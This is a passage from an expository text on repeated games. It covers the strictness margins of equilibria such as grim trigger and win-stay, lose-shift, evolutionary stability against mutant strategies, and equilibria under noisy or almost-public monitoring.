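The margins of one-shot deviations also give a lower bound on the loss from any deviation that changes play. By the Bellman argument, the total loss from a deviation is the discounted sum of the losses from its separate changes of action, and in an SPE none of these is negative. Suppose that player i's play first departs from a strict SPE at history h, t rounds after the start. The loss from that departure alone is at least δᵗmᵢ(h), which is positive, and later actions cannot recover it. So a strategy gives player i the same payoff as σᵢ only if it produces the same play. The same argument applies from any later history, whether or not equilibrium play reaches it.

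For example, a single defection from win-stay, lose-shift lowers a player's discounted payoff by 2.2 at δ = 0.8. A player who defects in every round alternates between payoffs of 5 and 0, so the discounted total is 13.9 instead of 20, a loss of 6.1. A player who waits ten rounds before defecting loses at least 0.8¹⁰ × 2.2, or about 0.24, discounted to the first round.

### The margins in the running example

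With payoffs 5, 4, 0 and −1, the values from the one-shot tests give these margins. A negative margin means that the deviation is profitable.

| Strategy | Situation | Margin | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | any | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | cooperating | 4/(1 − δ) − 5 | 15 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | punishing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | after matching actions | 4δ − 1 | 2.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
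| Win-stay, lose-shift | after different actions | 4δ + 1 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Tit-for-tat | after both cooperated, or only this player defected | (5δ − 1)/(1 − δ²) | 8.3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | after only the other defected, or both did | −(5δ − 1)/(1 − δ²) | −8.3 | −1.2 | 0 |

Always defect, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift are strict SPEs at both δ = 0.8 and δ = 0.4. At δ = 0.2, grim trigger and tit-for-tat are both weak. Grim trigger has a tie only in the cooperative state, while tit-for-tat has a tie in every state.

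A large margin on path is a poor guide to the margins elsewhere. Grim trigger punishes defection far more heavily than win-stay, lose-shift does, yet at δ = 0.8 its smallest margin is 1, compared with 2.2 for win-stay, lose-shift. Cooperating by mistake during the punishment lowers a player's payoff more under win-stay, lose-shift because it also delays the return to cooperation. By smallest margin, win-stay, lose-shift is stricter whenever δ is above 0.5, even though grim trigger is an equilibrium over a wider range of discount factors. Smallest margins are also somewhat relevant to what learning players end up doing.

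The size of a margin depends on the units. If all totals are multiplied by 1 − δ, as many authors do, grim trigger's punishment margin is 0.2 at δ = 0.8 and 0.01 at δ = 0.99, and it shrinks towards zero as players become more patient. Mailath and Olszewski correct for this by dividing by 1 − δ again. They call a profile patiently strict if its margins, on the scale of the table, stay above some fixed positive number for every δ close enough to 1. Grim trigger is one of their examples. Win-stay, lose-shift also qualifies with the payoffs of the running example, since its smallest margin rises towards 3.

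### Margins that shrink towards zero

If the joint machine has finitely many states, the smallest margin in a strict SPE is positive. With infinitely many states, there may be no smallest margin. For example, suppose that δ = 0.5 and both players cooperate until someone defects. If the first defection comes in round t, both players defect in rounds t + 2 and 2t + 3 and cooperate in all the others. Any further deviation leads to permanent defection.

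A player who defects in round t gains 1 at once. The mutual defection two rounds later lowers the player's payoff by 4, which is worth exactly 1 in round t and cancels this gain. The net loss is therefore the further loss of 4 in round 2t + 3, which is worth 4 × 0.5ᵗ⁺³ = 0.5ᵗ⁺¹ in round t. This margin is 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second and 1/2048 in the tenth. The profile is a strict SPE, since the other one-shot deviations lose as well, but its margins approach zero as t grows, so a very small extra reward for defecting in a late round would upset it.

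McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly strict equilibrium for repeated games with private monitoring and communication*, rule out such cases by fixing η > 0 and requiring every deviation to lower the deviator's payoff by at least η at every public history. They exempt "trivial" deviations, which change neither current payoffs and actions nor anything later. Players in their games send one another messages, so one trivial deviation is to change a message that everybody ignores.

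This requirement limits how hard players can punish one another. In the running game with η = 1.5, always defect and grim trigger both fail it, because their punishment margin is only 1. When both players defect, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 in the current round, so the rest of the loss has to come from a future that is better after defecting than after cooperating. That better future makes the punishment milder. McLean and colleagues derive a bound under which no equilibrium with η = 1.5 can hold a player's average payoff below 0.5, whereas permanent defection holds it at 0. When η is 1 or less, the bound is 0 and the requirement doesn't limit punishment.

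### Where ties come from

The simplest source of a tie is a discount factor exactly at its threshold. Grim trigger ties at δ = 0.2 and win-stay, lose-shift at δ = 0.25. The incumbent's threat to fight every entrant ties at δ = 2/3. A small change in δ breaks these ties. At δ = 0.21, grim trigger's margin in the cooperative state is 0.06, and at δ = 0.19 the strategy is no longer an equilibrium. An analyst can usually treat such a tie as the edge of a region where the equilibrium is strict.

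Ties also appear when players make punishments as harsh as they can. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, studied profiles that consist of an initial path and one punishment path for each player. If a single player deviates from any of these paths, including a punishment path, play switches to the start of that player's punishment path. To find which paths an SPE can support, it is enough to punish any deviation with the SPE that is worst for the player who deviated. Abreu calls the collection of these worst punishments an optimal penal code.

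Ray's lecture notes on repeated games work through an example of Abreu's, in which two firms choose low, medium or high output:

| | Firm 2: low | Firm 2: medium | Firm 2: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: low | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| Firm 1: medium | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| Firm 1: high | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The firms would like to keep output low and get 10 each, but either could get 15 by switching to medium. The only equilibrium of a single round is medium output for both. The threat of playing it forever after deters cheating only if δ is at least 5/8. At δ = 0.6, the firms need a harsher punishment.

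One possible punishment is a single round in which both firms choose high output, followed by a return to low output. If either firm deviates, the punishment starts again. The punishment is worth −15 + 0.6 × 25 = 0 to each firm. A firm that chooses low output during the punishment gets 0 now and then faces the same punishment, worth 0, so it is indifferent. The punishment is an SPE at δ = 0.6 only because of this indifference, and it fails at any lower δ.

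The other possibility is to punish only the firm that cheated. The cheat produces low output forever while its rival produces high output, so the cheat gets 0 and the rival 7 in every round. If the rival stops punishing, the two firms switch roles. This punishment is also worth 0 to the cheat, and no punishment can be worse, because a firm can always get at least 0 by keeping its output low. But here both firms would lose by deviating. The cheat would lose 4 by producing more. The rival would lose 2.5, because it gets 17.5 from punishing and would get 15 from stopping. Two equally severe punishments can therefore differ in strictness, and the harshest one need not be weak.

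That depends on the firms having only three levels of output. If they can choose any quantity, they can keep making a punishment slightly harsher until the punished firm is indifferent between following it and cheating on it. For symmetric games, Ray proves that in the worst equilibrium where all players take the same action after every history, following the punishment and cheating on it give the same payoff. The harshest possible punishment in a model with continuous choices is therefore likely to be a weak equilibrium.

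Mailath and Olszewski show that when players are patient enough, requiring strictness rules out hardly any payoffs. In a two-player game, if a pair of actions gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other can force on them, then for all δ close enough to 1 there is a patiently strict SPE in which they play this pair in every round. If either player deviates, both carry out a punishment for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original pair.

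Randomisation also creates ties, and changing δ does not remove them. A player who mixes at some history is indifferent between the actions being mixed, so a strict SPE must be pure after every history. Repeated matching pennies therefore has no strict SPE, because each player could predict the moves of an opponent using a pure strategy and win every round. Some theorists introduce indifference on purpose, notably in games where players see only private signals of one another's actions.

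Finally, some choices don't matter to the player who makes them. Suppose the stage game had two buttons for defecting, with the same payoffs, and no strategy depended on which one a player pressed. Every state in which someone defects would then contain a tie, although the incentives to cooperate would be unchanged. Mailath and Olszewski call an SPE pseudo-strict if every deviation that ties gives the player the same payoff now and leads to the same play later.

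### A tie that does no harm: refundable deposits

Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round unravels by backward induction. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this. After each round, once the players have seen one another's actions, each may pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary. The intermediary returns the deposits at the end of the game, except to the player who first departed from the planned actions or payments. The threat of losing the deposit deters defection in the last round, when no future rounds remain in which to punish it.

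For example, suppose the running game lasts two rounds, with δ = 0.8 and a deposit of 2 per round. On path, both players cooperate and pay the deposit in each round, and each gets 4 back at the end. In the last round, following the plan gives a player 4 − 2 + 4 = 6, while defecting and paying nothing gives 5. In the first round, following the plan is worth 4 − 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8, and defecting is again worth 5. After any departure, the strategies have both players defect and pay no more deposits. The player who did not depart first can still recover their deposits.

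Suppose player 1 defects in the first round. Player 2 should then pay nothing. Paying 2 straight away would lose 0.4, because the refund comes a round later and is worth only 1.6. Paying 2 after the last round loses nothing, because the intermediary returns it immediately. Player 2 is indifferent there, so the margin is 0 and the profile is not a strict SPE. It is still an SPE, since the definition requires only that no deviation gives a higher payoff, which is why Salizzoni and colleagues note the tie in their proof and move on.

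How player 2 breaks the tie also makes no difference, because the game is over by then and the payment affects nobody else's payoff or choices. Both this game and Osborne and Rubinstein's example of the two objects have weak SPEs, but in their example the tie-break can change the outcome, because player 1's best proposal depends on how player 2 would respond to an offer of nothing.

The deposit scheme requires the equilibrium to be strict on the path of play. Salizzoni and colleagues start from a path in the infinitely repeated game and require that, in every round, following it beats the best deviation by at least some ε > 0, where a deviation is punished by a return to a stage-game equilibrium. Deposits earn no interest, so each one costs the player something, and only ε can cover that cost. The proof sets the deposit at ½(1 − δ)ε per round. The discounted cost of all the deposits then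 stays below ε/2 however long the game lasts, while the sum due back at the end grows with every round. For mutual cooperation at δ = 0.8, ε can be as high as 15, which makes the deposit 1.5. At δ = 0.2 the margin is 0, so the proof leaves no room for a deposit.

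## Testing an equilibrium against mutant strategies

Whether a tie between strategies does any harm can depend on which other strategies are present. Evolutionary game theorists imagine a large population whose members inherit or copy their strategies and meet in random pairs. The more a strategy earns, the more members of the next generation use it. Members don't compare strategies, so they don't deliberately choose between tied ones. If a mutant strategy earns exactly what the established strategy earns, how common it becomes is a matter of chance.

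### Evolutionary stability and neutral mutants

John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed the standard test in 1973. Let U(A, B) be the total payoff of strategy A against strategy B. A strategy S is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every other strategy M, either

- U(S, S) > U(M, S), or
- U(S, S) = U(M, S) and U(S, M) > U(M, M).

Almost everyone a rare mutant meets plays S, so the first line usually determines whether the mutant can spread. If the mutant does as well against S as S does against itself, the result depends on the rare meetings with mutants, and S must do better against the mutants than they do against one another. A strategy is neutrally stable if it passes the same test with ≥ in place of the last >. Such a strategy never does worse than a rare mutant, but it may do no better, because a neutral mutant earns exactly as much.

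At δ = 0.8, grim trigger easily resists invasion by always defect. Two grim-trigger players get 20 each, while a defector who meets a grim-trigger player gets 5. Grim trigger earns a higher average payoff than always defect until defectors make up 15/16 of the population. Theorists call this share grim trigger's invasion barrier against always defect.

A strict SPE in which both players use the same strategy is always neutrally stable. A mutant can tie with such a strategy only by producing the same play. Two such mutants also produce that play when they meet, so all payoffs in the second line are equal.

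### Why no pure strategy is an ESS

Ties like these also mean that no pure strategy passes the stronger test of being an ESS. Every pure strategy has mutants that differ from it only after histories that never occur when it meets itself, so all four payoffs in the definition are equal. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein made this point in 1984. It became widely known through Boyd and Lorberbaum's 1987 paper, *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, which used the result to cast doubt on Robert Axelrod's conclusions about the evolution of reciprocity.

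Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton argued in 1981 that tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable if the players are likely enough to meet again. In their test, a mutant invades only if it earns more against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat earns against itself. Tit-for-tat therefore resists every mutant when it is a Nash equilibrium, which with the running payoffs is when δ is at least 1/5. Boyd and Lorberbaum required mutants to do strictly worse, which no pure strategy can guarantee.

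Two mutant strategies together can reduce tit-for-tat's share of the population. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects first and then copies the other player, while tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row. At δ = 0.8, a suspicious player earns 11.7 against tit-for-tat, which earns 20 against itself, so suspicious players cannot spread. Tit-for-two-tats also earns 20 against tit-for-tat, so it is neutral. But against a suspicious player, tit-for-tat earns only 8.3, because the two take turns defecting, while tit-for-two-tats earns 15. As long as mutation keeps supplying a few suspicious players, tit-for-two-tats spreads and tit-for-tat declines.

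In 1995 Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak showed that the two claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of stability. In repeated games, some strategies can keep any single rare mutant from spreading, but none is sure to drive every mutant out. Bendor and Swistak also found that the weaker kind of stability rules out little, since strategies with any amount of cooperation can have it. They therefore compared the size of the invasion that each strategy can resist, and found conditionally cooperative strategies such as tit-for-tat the most robust. At δ = 0.8, for example, grim trigger resists defectors up to 15/16 of the population, while always defect resists grim trigger only up to 1/16.

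### An invasion in two steps

A neutral mutant can still do damage by making room for another. Here are the totals for three strategies at δ = 0.8, with the row player's payoff in each cell:

| | Against grim trigger | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Always cooperate | 20 | 20 | −5 |
| Always defect | 5 | 25 | 0 |

Suppose everyone uses grim trigger. A mutant that always cooperates earns 20, the same as everybody else, so its share of the population can drift up or down. A rare defector earns only 5 when everyone uses grim trigger, but if the cooperating mutant's share reaches x, the defector earns 25x + 5(1 − x) = 5 + 20x. This is more than 20 when x exceeds 3/4, so defectors can then enter the population.

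Whether defectors take over depends on how much grim trigger is left. In the replicator equation, the standard model of a very large population, each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. With the payoffs in the table, grim trigger's share g grows at the rate d(16g − 1), where d is the share of defectors. If g is between 1/16 and 1/4, defectors spread at first by exploiting the cooperators, but grim trigger also grows and eventually drives the defectors out. If g is below 1/16, grim trigger shrinks along with the cooperators, and defectors take over permanently. In this model, cooperation therefore collapses completely only if cooperators exceed 15/16 of the population, not just the 3/4 at which defectors can start to spread.

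Tit-for-tat would give the same table. *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) uses tit-for-tat for its version of this invasion. Grim trigger is a strict SPE at δ = 0.8 and tit-for-tat is not an SPE, yet both can be invaded in the same way. Grim trigger's payoff advantage in the punishment state can't keep out a mutant that refuses to punish, because the punishment state never arises in a population where everyone cooperates.

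### A path out of every equilibrium

van Veelen (2012), in *Robustness against indirect invasions*, calls this sequence an indirect invasion, and calls a strategy robust if no neutral mutant can open the door to a mutant with a real advantage. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, prove that no equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is robust in this sense if another round is likely enough. Each has what they call a stepping-stone path out.

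Van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, give a simple way to build a path out of an equilibrium with some cooperation. The mutant is a copy of the established strategy's machine, with its transitions redirected so that an unexpected defection leads to the same state as the expected cooperation. It therefore plays the usual sequence of actions whatever the other player does. It is neutral, because nobody in the population does anything unexpected. But always defect earns more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself, since a defector escapes punishment and gains 1 in every round in which the mutant cooperates. For both grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, this mutant is always cooperate.

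The path from always defect towards cooperation starts with suspicious tit-for-tat, a neutral mutant because it defects for ever against a defector. A second mutant can then cooperate in the first two rounds and copy the other player afterwards. At δ = 0.8 it loses 1.8 in total against a defector and earns 15 against a suspicious player, who answers its first cooperation with cooperation. So it profits once suspicious players make up about 11 percent of the population, far less than the 3/4 that defectors need in the other direction.

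Always defect is robust if δ is below 1/6. A player who cooperates first among defectors loses 1 and can gain at most 5 in each later round, for a discounted total of at most 5δ/(1 − δ). This total is less than 1 when δ is below 1/6, so no neutral mutant can make cooperation profitable.

A path that exists could still be too unlikely to occur, so García and van Veelen simulated evolution. In the 2018 version, each individual was a machine with any number of states. Everyone started as a defector, and individuals met in random pairs in every generation. Each member of the next generation got a parent at random, with probability proportional to the parent's payoff. One time in 10,000, a mutation added or deleted a state, changed an action or redirected a transition. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, and δ was 0.75.

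In populations of 512 and 1,024, long spells of cooperation alternated with long spells of defection. To see why each spell ended, the program recorded which strategies made up at least 90 percent of the population and whether the next strategy to enter was neutral, better or worse. An earlier version, *In and out of equilibrium* (2010), reports that runs typically moved from one equilibrium to the next through a series of indirect invasions. It concludes that the population is on average somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative, even though no equilibrium lasts.

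André doubts that such processes shape animal behavior. Selection that depends on mutants meeting other mutants is weak, because it is proportional to how common mutants are, and it can matter only if all other forces are very weak. This objection is less serious if the first step needs no selection. By drift alone, the descendants of a single cooperator among 1,000 grim players have about a 1 in 750 chance of reaching 3/4 of the population. In a larger population each mutant's chance is smaller, but proportionally more mutants appear. A bigger problem is that drift takes longer in larger populations. It would take roughly a million generations in a population of a million, and in that time any slight advantage on either side would decide the outcome.

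### Charging for complexity

One such advantage is simplicity. Always cooperate needs one state and grim trigger needs two, so if every state lowers a strategy's payoff, grim trigger does strictly worse than always cooperate instead of tying with it. Van Veelen and García (2012) show that, under this assumption, an equilibrium strategy can't contain any state that goes unused when the strategy meets itself. Cooperative strategies must therefore start by defecting, so that they use their punishment states at least once.

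One example is a strategy that defects in the first round, cooperates from then on, and returns to the start after any defection by the other player. In the running game this is an equilibrium from δ just above 1/4 if the costs are low enough, and at δ = 0.8 it earns 16 before costs. It too has a neutral mutant, which defects once and then cooperates whatever happens. Both strategies have two states, so they have the same cost. A player who always defects earns 20 against the mutant, while the mutant earns 16 against itself.

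Always defect, on the other hand, becomes an ESS as soon as states cost anything, because every strategy that imitates it with more states is now worse. It also has an invasion barrier that holds against all mutants. With the running payoffs the barrier is at least

(1/δ − 1)/4,

which is 1/16 at δ = 0.8, however small the cost per state. This analysis suggests that defection should win in the long run.

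However, in the simulations in *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019), the published version, average cooperation can lie anywhere between zero and the level without complexity costs, depending on how small the costs are and how large the population is. When a state costs very little, suspicious tit-for-tat is almost neutral among defectors and can still become more common through drift, and from there cooperation can start. A larger population averages out more of the chance variation, so the same small cost has more effect and cooperation declines. The ESS test treats a tiny disadvantage and a large one alike, so it predicts the behavior of finite populations badly when the costs are close to zero.

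### Players who make mistakes

Strict punishments failed to protect grim trigger because nobody ever had to punish. If players occasionally make mistakes, they sometimes do have to punish. Robert Boyd proved in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that if individuals always have some chance of making a mistake, a pure strategy can be an ESS, but it has to be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of actions.

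A formula from Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, shows how this works. The difference between what S and a mutant M earn against S is

U(S, S) − U(M, S) = Σ δᵗ p(h) [V(S | h) − V(M | h)].

The sum runs over the histories h at which M first departs from S. The number of rounds before h is t, the probability that h occurs is p(h), and the bracketed term is the loss in continuation value from playing M instead of S from h on. Without mistakes, p(h) is zero for every history off the path, so a mutant that departs only at such histories loses nothing. With mistakes, every history has positive probability, so the sum is positive if all the losses are, as in a strict SPE.

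For example, suppose each player in the running game does the opposite of what they intend in 1 percent of rounds, with δ = 0.8. Two grim players now earn about 18.4 each, because a mistake eventually starts the punishment. A mutant that always cooperates does as well as they do until then, but earns about 1 less in each round of punishment, for an expected total loss of 0.36. This breaks the tie, so grim trigger is an ESS. If mistakes are ten times rarer, the loss shrinks to 0.04. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs chance when the relative difference in payoff exceeds one divided by the population size. If offspring are proportional to payoff, a mistake rate of 1 percent protects grim trigger in populations above about 50, and a rate of 0.1 percent only in populations above about 500.

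Boyd's two examples are unconditional defection and contrite tit-for-tat, a modified version of tit-for-tat. Ordinary tit-for-tat does not qualify, because after a mistake a patient player would rather forgive than start an endless exchange of defections. Contrite tit-for-tat avoids this by distinguishing justified from unjustified defections. A player who defects without cause must cooperate in the next round while the victim defects once, and then both cooperate again. At δ = 0.8, without mistakes, the wrongdoer expects 15 from accepting the punishment and 12 from defecting again. The victim expects 21 from punishing and 20 from letting it go. In the cooperative state, cooperating gives 20 and defecting gives 17. Since every deviation lowers the payoff by at least 1, sufficiently rare mistakes do not reverse any of these comparisons.

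In 1983, Selten proposed a related test that extends trembling-hand perfection to evolving populations. A strategy passes if it is a limit of evolutionarily stable strategies (ESSs) of games with trembles, as the trembles shrink to zero.

In the entry game, suppose that members of one population play both roles, and that all of them stay out as entrants and would fight as incumbents. A mutant that stays out but would accommodate is neutral, since nobody enters. If such mutants drift above half of the population, entering becomes better than staying out, and the empty threat no longer deters entry. If entrants sometimes enter by mistake, the fighters lose 2 each time, so selection favors accommodation even without drift.

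Mistakes restore evolutionary stability without reducing the number of equilibria much. At δ = 0.8 with rare mistakes, always defect, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and contrite tit-for-tat are all evolutionarily stable. Dal Bó and Pujals therefore use a stricter test, which requires a strategy to repel invasions of some fixed size by any combination of other strategies, however patient the players are and however rare the mistakes.

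Always defect fails the test because its barrier against grim trigger falls from 1/16 at δ = 0.8 to 1/400 at δ = 0.99. Grim trigger fails because it never returns to cooperation after a defection, even a mistaken one. At δ = 0.99 and with mistakes in 1 percent of rounds, two grim trigger players earn about 136 each out of a possible 400, while two players using win-stay, lose-shift earn about 388 each. Dal Bó and Pujals prove that win-stay, lose-shift passes if payoffs are like those of the running game, where it is an equilibrium for patient players. They acknowledge that experiments with people have given the strategy little support.

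### Taking turns

All of this assumes that the players move at the same time, but vampire bats that share blood and people who do one another favors usually take turns. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) compares simultaneous and alternating moves for strategies that depend only on each player's most recent action. Players can randomise, and they earn their long-run average payoff.

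The order of moves affects which of these strategies sustain full cooperation only when players make mistakes. When moves are simultaneous, win-stay, lose-shift is an ESS if the benefit of cooperation is more than twice its cost and mistakes are rare enough. But if two players take turns, the strategy doesn't let them recover from a mistake. Suppose player 2 defects by accident. Player 1, having been exploited, defects. Player 2 sees that both have defected and cooperates, but player 1 has just gained from defecting and defects again, so player 2 goes back to defecting. Player 1 now sees two defections and cooperates, and player 2 defects again. They keep defecting twice for each time they cooperate, until another mistake happens to restore full cooperation.

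No other deterministic rule of this kind can replace it. When player 1 is about to move, player 2's next action will depend only on player 2's own last action and on what player 1 does now. Player 1's earlier action no longer matters, so player 1's best reply never needs to depend on it. A strategy that is strictly best against itself must then depend only on the other player's last action, which leaves always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and the opposite of tit-for-tat. With mistakes and the running payoffs, patient players gain by deviating from always cooperate, tit-for-tat and its opposite, so only always defect remains. In the simultaneous game, player 2's current action depends on both players' last actions, so player 1's own last action still matters and win-stay, lose-shift can be strict.

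Stable cooperation between players who take turns therefore requires randomising. Park and colleagues show that the strategies that sustain it always cooperate after the other player has cooperated. After mutual defection, they must cooperate with the exact probability that makes the other player indifferent between always cooperating and tit-for-tat. One example, stochastic firm-but-fair, never cooperates after being exploited. With a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and mistakes in 1 percent of moves, it cooperates with a probability of about 0.79 after mutual defection. Because the other player is indifferent, every strategy that always reciprocates cooperation is a neutral mutant, so none of these equilibria is an ESS.

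In simulations with populations of 100 and mistakes in 2 percent of moves, players who take turns cooperate less than players who move together, but the gap is smaller than the theory might suggest. Park and colleagues explain that in a finite population chance eventually overturns even an ESS. Average cooperation also depends on how quickly cooperative strategies reappear after a collapse.

### Large populations with many mutants

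Whether a population cooperates can depend on how many mutants arise. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations of up to 100,000, much larger than in most earlier work. Players had at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing the opposite of what their strategy prescribes. In one test, cooperation cost 95 percent of the benefit it gave, a ratio at which earlier studies usually found little cooperation. With 1,000 players, strong selection and mutation rates between 0.5 and 5 percent, the population spent nearly all its time cooperating. At mutation rates below 0.01 percent, it spent more time defecting.

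Among 100 players, more mutation shortened the periods of cooperation, but among 500 or 1,000 it left them as long or made them longer, up to a threshold mutation rate. Nowak finds that cooperation typically ends because reciprocators drift towards being too lenient, which is the first step in the invasion of grim trigger. In a large population, mutation maintains a diverse mix of strategies that slows this drift.

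The payoff table suggests how this can work. Against a defector, grim trigger loses 1 and always cooperate loses 5. If mutation keeps 1 percent of the population defecting, always cooperate earns 0.04 less than grim trigger on average, about 0.2 percent of its payoff. This difference is too small to matter among 100 players, but it outweighs chance in populations above about 500. Mutation also shortens the periods of defection, because it produces the reciprocators that can invade in clusters. Above a mutation rate of about 5 percent, however, mutation overwhelms selection, and the population of 1,000 settles at an intermediate level of cooperation.

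## Testing an equilibrium against noisy signals and noisy payoffs

One way to test an equilibrium is to let players make mistakes in carrying out their actions while keeping the game fixed. Another is to change the game slightly, by adding noise to what players observe or earn, and check whether the new game has an equilibrium in which they behave almost as before. No model matches a real situation exactly, so an equilibrium that fails this second test is a doubtful guide to behavior. Positive margins help an equilibrium pass, but they are not sufficient.

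### When everyone sees the same noisy signal

Members of a cartel usually can't see one another's secret discounts, but they can all see the market price. In the standard model, everyone observes the same signal y after each round, and its probability ρ(y | a) depends on the action profile a. A player's payoff depends only on the signal and the player's own action, so it reveals nothing more about what the others did. The entries in the payoff table are averages over the possible signals. Because past actions stay hidden, subgame perfection again rules out no Nash equilibria.

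The substitute is the perfect public equilibrium (PPE). A public strategy names an action after every sequence of past signals and ignores the player's own past actions. A PPE is a profile of public strategies that is a Nash equilibrium after every such sequence. Because everyone's behavior depends on the same record, nobody needs to form beliefs about hidden actions. Mailath and Morris note that if every signal can follow every action profile, every Nash equilibrium in public strategies is a PPE.

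The one-step test carries over with one change. The next state of the joint machine now depends on the signal, so each entry of the augmented stage game contains an expected continuation value:

uᵢ(a) + δ Σ ρ(y | a) Vᵢ(s_y).

The sum runs over the signals, and s_y is the state that follows signal y. The profile is a PPE exactly when, in every state, the prescribed actions are a Nash equilibrium of this game.

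Suppose that the signal in the running game is either good or bad. It is good with probability p if both players cooperate, q if one defects, and r if both do. Under grim trigger, both cooperate until the first bad signal and then defect for ever. Cooperation is worth V = 4/(1 − δp), and a player who defects once gains 1 but lowers the chance of a good signal from p to q. The strategy passes if

δ(p − q)V ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/(5p − 4q).

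Without noise, p is 1 and q is 0, and the threshold for δ is 1/5. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, it rises to 0.4. At δ = 0.8, this noise lowers the value of cooperation from 20 to 14.3, because a bad signal ends it after ten rounds on average even if nobody defects. The profile is still strict, with a margin of 3.6 in the cooperative state and 1 in the punishment state.

### When the signals differ slightly

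Suppose two firms learn the market price from different brokers, whose reports nearly always agree. Mailath and Morris call this almost-public monitoring. For some small ε, the probability that everyone receives a version of signal y is within ε of y's probability in the public game, and anyone who receives a version of y believes with probability at least 1 − ε that the others did too. Each player can still run the old machine on their own signals, but the machines may be in different states without either player knowing.

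*Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris 1999, published 2002) asks which equilibria survive this change. A strict PPE does if it has bounded recall, meaning that the last L signals always determine the players' actions, for some fixed number L. The players have probably seen the same last L signals, so they are probably in the same state, however long they have been playing. The small remaining doubt can't reverse a choice that is better by a positive margin, but it could if two actions tied.

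Grim trigger has no such limit on its memory, since one bad signal affects play forever. With the probabilities above, r = 0.2 and δ = 0.8, suppose the two players' signals disagree about once in 1,000 rounds. Player 1 sees a bad signal in the first round and starts to defect. Player 2 almost certainly saw it too, but with probability 0.001 player 2 saw a good one and is still cooperating. Each good signal that player 1 sees after that is 2.5 times as likely if player 2 is cooperating (0.5) as if player 2 is defecting (0.2), so it multiplies the odds that player 2 is still cooperating by about 2.5. After seven good signals in a row, player 1 puts the probability that player 2 is still cooperating at about 38 percent. Continuing to defect is worth 3.2, while going back to grim trigger's cooperative state is worth 4.4. Player 1 should therefore stop punishing, so grim trigger is not even a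 Nash equilibrium of the new game.

The history in this example occurs with a probability of only about two in a million, so the expected gain from deviating, measured from the first round, is negligible, and grim trigger is still very nearly an equilibrium. The failure matters more if we expect players to choose optimally at every history they reach.

If q is below r, good signals during the punishment suggest that the other player is punishing as well, and grim trigger survives as long as each player's signal is either good or bad. With richer signals, grim trigger can fail. Mailath and Morris let player 1 tell two kinds of good signal apart, one of which is more likely when the other player cooperates. After a long enough run of that kind, player 1 prefers to stop punishing. They generalize this to strict PPEs whose machines have finitely many states and in which an early signal can affect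 behavior indefinitely. If private signals are rich enough to shift beliefs in this way, no such profile is an equilibrium in any sufficiently close game.

To check whether a machine with K states has bounded recall, one can start two copies in different states that play could reach in the same round and feed both the same signals. If the copies can still differ after K(K − 1) signals, some pair of states must have occurred twice, so repeating the signals in between would keep them apart forever. Grim trigger fails this check because an endless run of good signals leaves one copy cooperating and the other defecting. The rule "cooperate after a good signal, defect after a bad one" passes because a single shared signal puts both copies in the same state. This rule is win-stay, lose-shift if the signal reveals exactly whether the two actions matched.

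Some forgiving strategies fail because they can leave players out of step. Suppose a bad signal sets off exactly two rounds of defection, during which players ignore further signals. If one player starts the punishment a round after the other, the repeated sequence bad, good, bad can keep them out of step forever. Defecting unless the last two signals were both good avoids this problem, because players who saw the same last two signals choose the same action.

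It is less clear how much cooperation bounded recall rules out. With perfect monitoring, Mailath and Olszewski show that patient players can reach essentially the full range of payoffs. With noisy public signals, Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota found versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which the set of equilibrium payoffs collapses if players must have bounded recall and always act alike. Mailath and Morris also had to correct their earlier proof that almost-public signals allow a wide range of payoffs, because one of its strategy profiles did not have bounded recall.

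### Doubt at the borderline

Short memory protects an equilibrium only if players rarely doubt that the others saw the same signal. Sugaya and Takahashi (2010), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, require only that the signals agree with high probability overall. In their example, each player reads an underlying number with a tiny error and calls the reading good if it is zero or more. The players nearly always agree, but a player whose reading is almost zero thinks the other's reading is as likely to be below zero as above it.

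The rule that defects for one round after each bad signal is a strict PPE when p = 0.9, q = r = 0.5 and δ = 0.8. Being in the cooperative state rather than the punishment state is then worth 5.9. Suppose a player thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses the player 1 now. It raises the chance of a good signal by 0.4 if the other cooperates and not at all otherwise, so the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.2 × 5.9 = 0.94, which is less than the loss. A player whose reading is just above zero therefore prefers to defect. With other numbers cooperating would be better, and a player just below zero would depart from the rule instead. Moving the cut-off slightly doesn't help, because players near the new one have the same doubt.

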